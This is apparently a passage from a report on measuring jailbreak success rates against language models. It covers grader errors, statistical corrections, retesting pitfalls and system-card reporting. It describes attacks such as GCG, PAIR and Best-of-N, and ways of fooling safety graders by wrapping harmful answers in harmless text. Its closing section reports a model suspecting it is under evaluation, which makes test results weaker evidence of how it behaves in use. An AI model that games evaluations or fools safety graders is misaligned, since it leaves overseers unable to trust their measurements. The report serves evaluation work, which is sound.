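Two of the graders ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 an attack success rate more than twice that of Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 a rate more than twice that of Llama 2. The human labels showed little difference, and the other six graders put the models within a percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, 14 of them responses to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI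 Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap between the models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Graders that return a score also need a cutoff. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale as successes, the rate was 4.6%. When they counted only the maximum score, as some earlier papers do, the rate for the same responses and scores fell to 1.3%, and κ fell from .65 to .31. For the judge with the 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10. A team can check how much the cutoff will affect the rate by looking at how the scores are spread before choosing one. It should also choose the cutoff before it sees the results, so that it can't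 pick whichever one gives the rate it was hoping for.

The experiment has several limits. Both models are obsolete, and the researchers ran GCG with less compute than its inventors did. All the requests are in English and come from one collection. One person wrote all the labels, and with only 48 successes, changing a few of them could reorder the better graders. The comparison between judges with and without rules is only suggestive, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt for Llama Guard 3 omitted the list of hazards that its developers include. The exact error rates may not apply to current models, but the finding that graders can disagree about identical responses still holds.

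### When the attack or the target changes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines how graders perform on responses unlike those their developers used to validate them. An attack can garble a model's output or make its phrasing odd, and each model has its own style of half-refusing. Some harms, such as subtle propaganda, may also be harder to recognise.

The researchers chose 100 HarmBench requests at random and sent them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods: repeated plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback during the search, Best-of-N and PAIR. A StrongREJECT classifier screened the responses, and people labelled only ones it flagged, 6,642 in total. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and the rest went to hired labellers who had passed a short quiz. Labels ran from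 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response rated 3 or higher counted as harmful even if its instructions would not work. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on which responses were harmful.

Only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to this number, apparently because the two percentages were swapped.) The researchers then tested four other graders, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the combination of attack and target. On repeated plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

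Moving the cutoff did not help, because the scores didn't reliably separate harmful responses from harmless ones. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a grader called JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

One automated grader had already judged every response in the sample harmful, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The results therefore don't show that graders are guessing in general. Suppose a campaign produces 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful responses. A grader that gets all the refusals and 55 of the doubtful responses right is correct 95.5% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the doubtful ones, slightly better than chance. The lower figure matters more for a success rate, because most of the real successes are among the doubtful responses. The study also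 can't show how many successes the initial screening missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

Schwinn and colleagues propose several remedies, including collecting multiple flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 25% of flagged responses are real successes and grading mistakes are independent, a set of five contains at least one real success 76% of the time. Mistakes on the same request are probably not independent, though, so the benefit may be smaller.

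Another remedy is to multiply the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

The researchers also published two test sets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. The researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. A suite of easily graded requests could also leave out some of the most important harms. JudgeStressTest collects 971 responses that nearly all the graders got wrong, for developers who want to build better graders.

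Juries of graders worked less well. On some requests, almost all the graders agreed on the wrong verdict. When all the other graders had misjudged a response, the remaining one was right at most 30% of the time.

### Graders that attackers can fool

Best-of-N probably did badly after the correction because each additional attempt gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. With an FPR of 3%, an attack that never works has a 78% chance of at least one reported success in 50 attempts, if the mistakes are independent. ASR@N can therefore rise with the number of attempts even if the target never complies.

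An attack that uses a judge's feedback can make this worse, even if nobody intends to cheat. The search favors whatever the judge accepts, including harmless text that it mistakes for a success. Schwinn and colleagues found that responses did not become consistently more harmful as the searches went on.

People can also fool graders deliberately. Gao put harmless text around harmful answers without changing the answers, and this reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct success verdicts by the three small LLM judges. It reversed only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's, but with access to the classifier's weights, Gao could fool it in 21 of 30 cases. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in judges that grade translations, code and maths. They found no defence that was best in every respect.

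A change of style can affect a grader's verdict even when it isn't meant to. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety graders on responses in different styles. According to Zhang's summary, small changes raised the share of harmful responses that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. A developer who teaches a model to write in a new style could therefore lower the reported attack success rate without making the model safer.

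### How grading errors change the rate

The effect of these errors on a one-shot success rate follows from simple counting. Let α be the true success probability. A share α of the responses are real successes, and the grader marks a share TPR of them as successes. The other 1 − α are failures, and the grader wrongly marks a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

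Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one grader can make two equally vulnerable targets look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both targets, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each:

- On target A, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16. The expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.
- On target B, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30. The expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

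Target B looks 14 points worse, and testing more prompts would only make the researchers more confident in this false difference. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not help either, since it is 80% for both targets.

In practice, graders do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two graders often marked one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The same problem can affect comparisons between attacks. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce confused answers more often, and some graders wrongly count those as successes.

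False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, which sounds accurate. Then

expected ASR = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0387, or 3.9%.

Out of 10,000 responses, the grader finds 90 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%, and only 90 of the 387 flagged responses, about a quarter, are real successes. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 3.9% to 3.4%.

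The same grader understates high success rates, because missed successes then outnumber false positives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate where the two kinds of error cancel out:

α = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

This grader's measured attack success rate matches the true rate when the true rate is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%. The grader overstates true rates below that and understates those above it. Grading errors therefore tend to make strong and weak models look more alike than they are, if the grader has the same error rates for both.

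### Correcting the rate

A team that knows the grader's error rates can turn the formula around:

corrected rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the grader above, this formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, which is the true rate. For targets A and B, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both equal to 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

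To estimate TPR and FPR, the team has people label a sample of responses and compares their labels with the grader's. The sample must include responses that the grader rejected, because labeling only the flagged responses, as in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, reveals the grader's precision but not how many successes it missed.

Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by precision. This works if the precision was measured on the same kind of test, but precision falls when successes are rarer. In Gao's data, about 45% of responses were harmful and the HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5%. If only 5% were harmful and its TPR and FPR stayed the same, the classifier would report a rate of about 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

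The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable when the two are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, one extra percentage point in the reported rate raises the corrected rate by ten. If the two are equal, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Graders as weak as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are therefore nearly impossible to correct on the doubtful responses.

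The team also has to measure the error rates on the same target and attack as the result it is correcting. If it used the error rates for target A to correct the result for target B, it would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73% instead of 50%. The HarmBench classifier's FPR was 16% in one study and 0.6% in another, so a borrowed figure can be far off.

Even with the right target and attack, the estimates of TPR and FPR are uncertain because they come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance, from which the 95% margin of error is

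1.96 × √[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR).

Here n is the number of responses in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. If people have labelled 1,000 failures and 100 successes for the grader that gave a rate of 3.9% on 10,000 responses, the corrected rate is 1% with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points, so even after labelling 1,100 responses the team can't rule out that the attack never works.

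Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate (FPR), so labelling more failures helps far more than labelling more successes. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

When flags are this rare, it is often better to have people read every flagged response. In the example, they would read 387 responses and find 90 real successes, or 0.9% of the total. They would miss the ten successes that the grader rejected, so they should also check a random sample of the rejected responses. Human review works only if the people grade well. Lee and colleagues assume that the team has already settled any disagreements between labellers, and no formula can correct for the lack of an agreed definition of success.

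### The case for automated graders

Despite these errors, automated graders have advantages, most obviously scale. Reading the 10,000 responses in Ofcom's fictional campaign would take a person weeks, and an attack such as Best-of-N may make that many attempts at a single request. Most large studies of attack success rates would not exist without automated grading.

Another advantage is repeatability, since anyone can rerun a published classifier on the same responses and expect nearly the same verdicts. Gao ran a compressed copy of the HarmBench classifier on a free processor and got the stored verdict for 98.7% of the responses. Human graders get tired and may change their minds. LLM judges hosted by a company are less repeatable than open ones because the company can update or withdraw them. A repeatable grader can still make the same mistakes every time.

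Automated graders are most convincing when the differences are large. Besides GCG, Wan and colleagues tested an attack that disables refusals by altering the model's internals. All eight graders gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. Nobody labelled its responses, so its true success rate is unknown, but a grader would have to make vastly more false positives on them than on GCG's to create such a gap by mistake. Similarly, Zhang's 12 prompts all produced the same safest and least safe models out of the six, and their results differed mainly in the order of those in between.

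This is good evidence for trusting a difference of 60 points, but much weaker evidence for trusting a difference of five. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several turns, used two recently published graders on the same benchmark, and the attack success rates they produced differed by about 30% for two of the target models. The reversal of Best-of-N's ranking in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also shows that an attack can rank first because of the grader, especially if it makes many more attempts than the others.

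Automated graders can also reduce how much people have to read. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, at least one of the eight graders flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses. These included at least 45 of the 48 successes, because Llama Guard 3 alone missed only three. A person could have found at least 94% of the successes by reading 12% of the responses. The saving depends on using graders that make different mistakes, because the person won't read a success that all of them miss.

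## Comparing results, reporting them and retesting after fixes

People usually want a success rate so they can compare it with another. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also measure its own quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity.

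Their imaginary medical trial, with its survival rates of 65% and 40%, shows why both conditions matter. To call the new drug superior, doctors have to show that the difference would hold for patients outside the trial, which a statistical test can help with. They also have to decide whether three-year survival is what they mean by "superior", since the drug might have severe side effects or cost more than most patients can pay.

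Comparing survival between two groups is meaningless if they were followed for different lengths of time, and a larger trial would not fix this. Even over equal periods, the comparison would be invalid if one hospital had recorded every patient it lost touch with as alive. Comparisons of attack success rates can go wrong in both ways. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 came from 392 responses per prompt and GCG's 0.31 from one, which is like following the groups for different periods. A grader that makes more mistakes on one model than on another is like the hospital that recorded missing patients as alive.

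### Three common claims

To claim that model A is safer than model B, a team has to test both models with the same kinds of request, the same number of attempts and the same kind of attacker. It also has to state exactly which product it attacked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An attack could therefore succeed on Mythos and fail on Fable even though the underlying model is the same. If a team compared Mythos with a competitor's filtered product, the result might reflect the filters more than the models.

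Sending both models the same attacks can also be unfair. If the team developed the attacks on model A, those attacks would exploit A's particular weaknesses. Many of the attacks that GPT-Red found for one target failed on the other eight. A fairer test lets the same attacker adapt to each model with the same effort. The rates are also valid only if the prompts ask for something forbidden, which many of the 160 discussed earlier did not, and the team knows the grader's error rates on both models.

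Whether one attack is better than another depends on the attacker's access to the model and the number of queries they can make. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a leaderboard that lists the access and average number of queries each attack needs. Against Llama 2 with a filter for improbable text, random search needed an average of 25 queries, PAIR 2,205 and GCG 12.8 million. An attack that succeeds slightly more often but needs the model's weights and millions of queries is no use to someone who can only use a chat window. Any new attack should also do better than repeating the plain request with the same number of queries.

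To claim that a fix worked, a team has to make sure that nothing else changed between the two tests. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing versions with and without the safety measures, and using the product's real interface as much as possible. Testers should report which interface they used, because a fix in the chat application may not protect customers who connect to the model directly. The team should also recheck the grader, because it may make different mistakes if retraining has changed how the model words its refusals.

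### Why a standard set-up is not enough

Many of these problems would be smaller if everyone ran tests the same way, as Mazeika and colleagues argued when they introduced HarmBench. They found nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers on automated attacks, and the papers rarely compared the same methods, so it was unclear how the methods ranked. The length of the target's response, a setting researchers had overlooked, could change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens.

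Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a test that graders should pass before they are used. A grader should count it as a success when the model first refuses and then complies. It should not count random harmless paragraphs or answers to a different harmful request. Many earlier graders did badly on these simple cases.

Chao and colleagues also complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce much of the research. Some papers withheld their attack prompts, and others relied on private code or on commercial models that kept changing. JailbreakBench therefore stores the prompt, response, verdict and number of queries for each attack, and keeps the system prompts and the grader constant. It leaves the design of attacks open because a competent attacker adapts to each defence.

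Chouldechova and colleagues agree that standards help but argue that they aren't enough. Their analogy is an intelligence test given in one language to all children, including some who don't speak it. The children's scores aren't comparable, even though the test is standardised.

In one jailbreak study, two graders ranked two Claude models' vulnerability in opposite orders. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At most one of these rankings can be right. A standard requiring everyone to use the same grader would end the disagreement, but everyone might then agree on the wrong ranking.

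JailbreakBench's own grader has the same weakness, even though its developers compared six graders on 300 responses labelled by three experts before choosing it. The grader they chose, Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the responses and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, attacks on a model that never complied would still appear to succeed about 12% of the time. The error rate is probably lower for ordinary refusals, because 100 of the 300 responses were harmless examples that the developers included because they resembled harmful ones.

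A good standard can still remove avoidable differences, and published responses let other people apply a better grader later. The second benefit may account for most of the standard's value.

### Intervals and tests

Even a coherent and valid comparison can be wrong by chance. The usual 95% margin of error works badly when successes are rare. With 2 successes on 100 prompts, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, and with no successes it gives a range of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

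[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 successes in 100 prompts, the interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. For no successes in 50, it runs from 0 to 7.1%, so a model that resists all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of one in 14.

Comparing two models on the same prompts calls for a paired test, which uses the fact that some prompts are harder than others for both models. Suppose a team sends 200 prompts to models A and B, once each:

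| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 152 | 18 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 26 |

Model A failed on 30 of the 200 prompts (15%) and model B on 44 (22%). McNemar's test uses only the 22 prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't, because the other 178 give no evidence about which model is safer. B failed alone on 18 of those 22 prompts and A on 4. If each model were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

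If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 200 prompts, an ordinary test for independent samples would give a probability of about 7%, and most researchers would call the result inconclusive. Using one shared set of prompts makes the test much more sensitive without extra work.

Other designs need other methods:

| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One rate, one verdict per prompt | Wilson interval |
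| Two rates from different prompts | Fisher's exact test, or an interval for the difference |
| Two rates from the same prompts, one verdict each | McNemar's test |
| The same prompts with several attempts each | Average the attempts for each prompt, then use a paired bootstrap |
| Groups of near-identical prompts | A bootstrap that draws whole groups |
| Many models or attacks at once | The test for the design, with Holm's correction |

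A bootstrap draws prompts at random from the test suite, with repeats allowed, until it has a new suite of the same size. It calculates the difference in attack success rate between the two models on that suite, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. Each draw takes a prompt together with all its attempts, because attempts at the same prompt are not independent. ASR@N is simpler to compare, since each prompt has a single verdict per model and McNemar's test applies directly.

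Holm's correction requires stronger evidence when a team makes many comparisons. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A study of 17 jailbreaks on eight models has 136 rates to compare, so without a correction it would almost certainly produce a few false discoveries.

None of these methods can detect a bad grader or a harmless prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about these systematic errors than about chance. Chance can easily shift a rate by five or ten points in a small sample, but changing the number of attempts has shifted rates by more than 50 points.

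### What happens after a campaign

The team first has to decide which findings are problems. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes checking whether each example falls under an existing policy, whether it breaks that policy, and whether the company needs a new one. Some campaigns explore subjects on which the company has no clear policy, so it may need to write one before it fixes the model.

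The team then ranks the problems. Ofcom says the response to a problem depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who have found one harmful response may not know how often the same prompt, or a similar one, would produce another. They need to repeat the attack before they rank it. A bank might still rank an attack that reveals a customer's records once in 500 attempts above one that gets a rude reply once in five.

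Microsoft suggests sending decision-makers a short, regular report with the main issues, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round. At the company, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. The right fix depends on where the weakness is:

- **Retraining** changes the model. Ofcom mentions removing harmful material from the training data or adding harmless examples. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a loop in which one model writes attacks, the company trains another model to resist them, and the process repeats.
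- **Filters** block prompts or responses, using either lists of forbidden words or classifiers. They can also block legitimate requests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would stop some harmless or borderline uses.
- **Ordinary software repairs** deal with weaknesses outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, which let a malicious file reach the company's internal systems. The service updated the component and cut off its network access. No amount of retraining would have helped.
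- **A limited or delayed release** buys time. OpenAI restricted access to Voice Engine, which generates synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

Ofcom also advises companies to keep the option of cancelling a release and, before the campaign starts, to reserve time and money for repairs. Some firms reportedly skip this phase. Repairs to open models are especially easy to undo, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its filters or retrain it.

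Finally, the team can save its successful attacks as a regression suite, a set of tests to rerun on every new version. Software developers use such suites to check whether old bugs have returned. The suites are also useful for language models, but their results are easy to misread.

### The retesting trap

Suppose a team tries 500 attacks, each of which works 20% of the time. About 100 succeed, and the team saves them. The developer then applies a fix that has no effect. When the team reruns the 100 saved attacks, about 20 succeed, so the fix appears to have cut successes by 80%.

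The team kept those attacks because they had worked once, but most had worked by luck, so fewer of them tend to work when retested. This is regression to the mean. Similarly, the pupils who score highest on a test of pure guesswork tend to score lower when they are tested again.

How large the illusion is depends on how much the attacks differ. In each of these invented campaigns, about 100 of 500 attacks succeed at first, and nobody fixes anything:

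| The 500 attacks | Successes when rerunning the saved 100 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All work 20% of the time | 20 | 80% |
| 100 work 60% of the time, 400 work 10% of the time | 40 | 60% |
| 100 always work, 400 never do | 100 | None |

In general, the expected success rate on the rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is each attack's probability of success. Freenor and colleagues found many weak attacks and fewer strong ones, so a real campaign probably resembles the middle row more than the last. False positives make the illusion worse, because some saved attacks never worked and the grader may not mark them as successes again.

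The simplest remedy is to rerun each saved attack several times on both the old and new versions. If 20 runs of each attack give 400 successes out of 2,000 on the old version and 390 on the new one, the fix has done almost nothing.

This still tests only attacks that the developer has seen. A filter may block only their exact wording, so the team also needs fresh attacks. It can write these with the same instructions as before, without selecting the ones that work, and send them to the model from before and after the fix. The team should then try to design attacks that get around the fix. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the best attack would succeed.

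A full retest might give these invented results:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 saved attacks, 20 runs each | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| 500 fresh attacks, one run each | 100 (20%) | 70 (14%) |
| 500 attacks written to get around the fix | Not applicable | 95 (19%) |

A developer who reported only the results from the saved attacks would announce a 95% reduction. The fresh attacks suggest a reduction of about a third, and an attacker who knows about the fix does nearly as well as before. The team should also send harmless requests to both versions to check whether the new one refuses more of them.

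Regression suites need repeated runs for the same reason. If an unfixed attack works 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. Ten runs reduce that chance to 11%, and 20 runs reduce it to about 1%.

Retests by outsiders are rare, but Ofcom cites one from 2023 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened the safeguards on ChatGPT-4 and Bard. Five months later, the chatbots produced false news stories as readily as before.

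One retest is seldom enough, because a fix can create new weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a company alternates between attacking and repairing a system until it resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the process to produce a system that nobody can break.

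### What system cards report

Developers publish many of their results in system cards. To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know the prompts, the budget, the settings, the grader and the raw counts. The table applies this checklist to the passages on jailbreaks and misuse in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September.

| Item | What a reader needs | Opus 5.5 executive summary |
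|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number, subjects and source | Names subjects such as illegal substances, biological weapons and surveillance, but gives no numbers |
| Budget | Attempts, turns or hours per goal | Separates single-turn from multi-turn tests, but gives no number of attempts |
| Settings | Version of the target and its safeguards | States that the tests of coding and computer-use agents left out the extra safeguards in the finished product |
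| Grader | Who or what graded, and its error rates on this model | Not specified |
| Raw counts | Successes and trials in each category | Comparisons in words, such as "slightly lower" |

An executive summary has to be short, and a reader should look for the missing items in the body of the card. But many people will read only the summary, and one extra line with counts would make it much more informative. A "slightly lower" rate of harmless responses could mean a fall from 99.5% to 99% or from 95% to 90%. Either fall would double the rate of harmful responses, from 0.5% to 1% in the first case and from 5% to 10% in the second.

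The summary includes unflattering results. Among the models Anthropic compared as agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. Reporting both results shows the trade-off. Anthropic also notes that a small drop in the election results was within the margin of error, which is more careful than calling it a decline.

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, shows why readers should check which model was tested. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, but its statement about jailbreaks concerns Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards. Combining the two results would describe a product that nobody had tested as a whole.

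Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This result is useful because it concerns the worst outcome rather than an average, but how reassuring it is depends on how the testers searched. Even after 1,000 independent attempts with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and that limit doesn't apply to an attacker with a better idea.

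According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the November card for Mythos 5.2 is more specific about one of its graders. In an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Anthropic published the definition of what the judge scored, the cutoff, and the share of transcripts above that cutoff for several models. This covers much of the grader item, but not the error rates. cheema still found the wording confusing and the results incomplete.

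Outside researchers can report some of these items too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, and both models resisted most of the attacks. Its abstract gives the number of base prompts (7,826 in ten categories), the name of the attack software and the method for rechecking every apparent success, which was a majority vote by three models. The recheck removes many false positives, but it can't recover successes that the first grader missed, so the final rate could be too low.

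Companies have a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, since criminals can use them. Chao and colleagues acknowledge this worry but think that publishing jailbreaks also helps developers train models to resist them. The worry applies only to the prompts, because a company can publish its budget, settings, error rates and counts without helping an attacker much.

### Examples or scores

Some practitioners prefer to leave scoring out of red teaming and measure harms afterwards. Microsoft's guide says that red teaming should reveal what can go wrong, and that readers should not treat the examples it produces as a measure of how common a harm is. The guide recommends a round of manual red teaming, followed by systematic measurement of the harms that the testers found. In 2024, Anthropic similarly described red teaming as a precursor to quantitative evaluation. Experts probe a model informally,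 learn which inputs work, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations for an automated test.

There are good reasons for this view. An open-ended search is a poor basis for a success rate, and if managers judged testers by that rate, the testers might spend their time on easy attacks.

Somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and a list of examples doesn't tell them whether it is safe enough. Ofcom recommends setting an attack success rate above which a model counts as unsafe, and Anthropic urges companies to tie red teaming to clear conditions for releasing a model. Examples also become less informative when every model fails. The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, so a list of its jailbreaks would not have shown the 40-fold improvement announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

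Microsoft and Anthropic both want measurement to follow exploration, so the two positions are closer than they look. Ahmad and colleagues also list new discoveries and better safety metrics among the benefits of red teaming. In practice, the two positions differ on whether a number from the exploratory stage should count as a measurement. It usually shouldn't, so a team that needs an attack success rate has to measure it separately.

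A company that sets a limit on the attack success rate has to fix the number of attempts, the prompts and the grader before it sees the results, because the number of attempts alone can change whether the model passes. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the model has a 1% chance of complying with each forbidden request on each attempt. The model passes comfortably with one attempt per request, but with ten attempts the expected success rate rises to 9.6% and it fails.

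### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model acting on its own does things its developer never intended.

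Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 43%, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, this is the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal state showed that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The two percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so the gap between them means little. Neither shows how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

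This is a serious problem for alignment evaluations. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't suspect one.

Misuse testing is less affected by a model's ability to detect tests, because a tester can send exactly what a criminal would send. If the prompt, earlier conversation, system prompt and settings are all the same, the model has no information that distinguishes the two, so its chance of complying is the same. A successful jailbreak is therefore still good evidence of a weakness, provided the test conditions match those in the real product. Filters outside the model also work the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

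Test prompts that don't look like real ones can distort the measured success rate. A model may recognize a test from a blunt request taken from a famous benchmark, or from an agent's task involving an obviously fake company. It might then refuse a request that it would have answered in a more natural form, making the measured rate too low. The rate could also be too high, because a model may comply more readily when a prompt appears to be a harmless test, much as the model in Microsoft's scam experiment cooperated after the testers assured it that no user would be harmed. Real attackers can exploit this by presenting their requests as tests.

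A red team can estimate the effect by writing two versions of each request with the same forbidden goal, one that looks like a benchmark item and one with the details a real user would include. It would send both versions to the model several times and compare the results for each pair. The team could use the difference to estimate how far its benchmark rate is from the rate for realistic requests. A difference would not prove that suspicion was the cause, since the added details could matter for other reasons.
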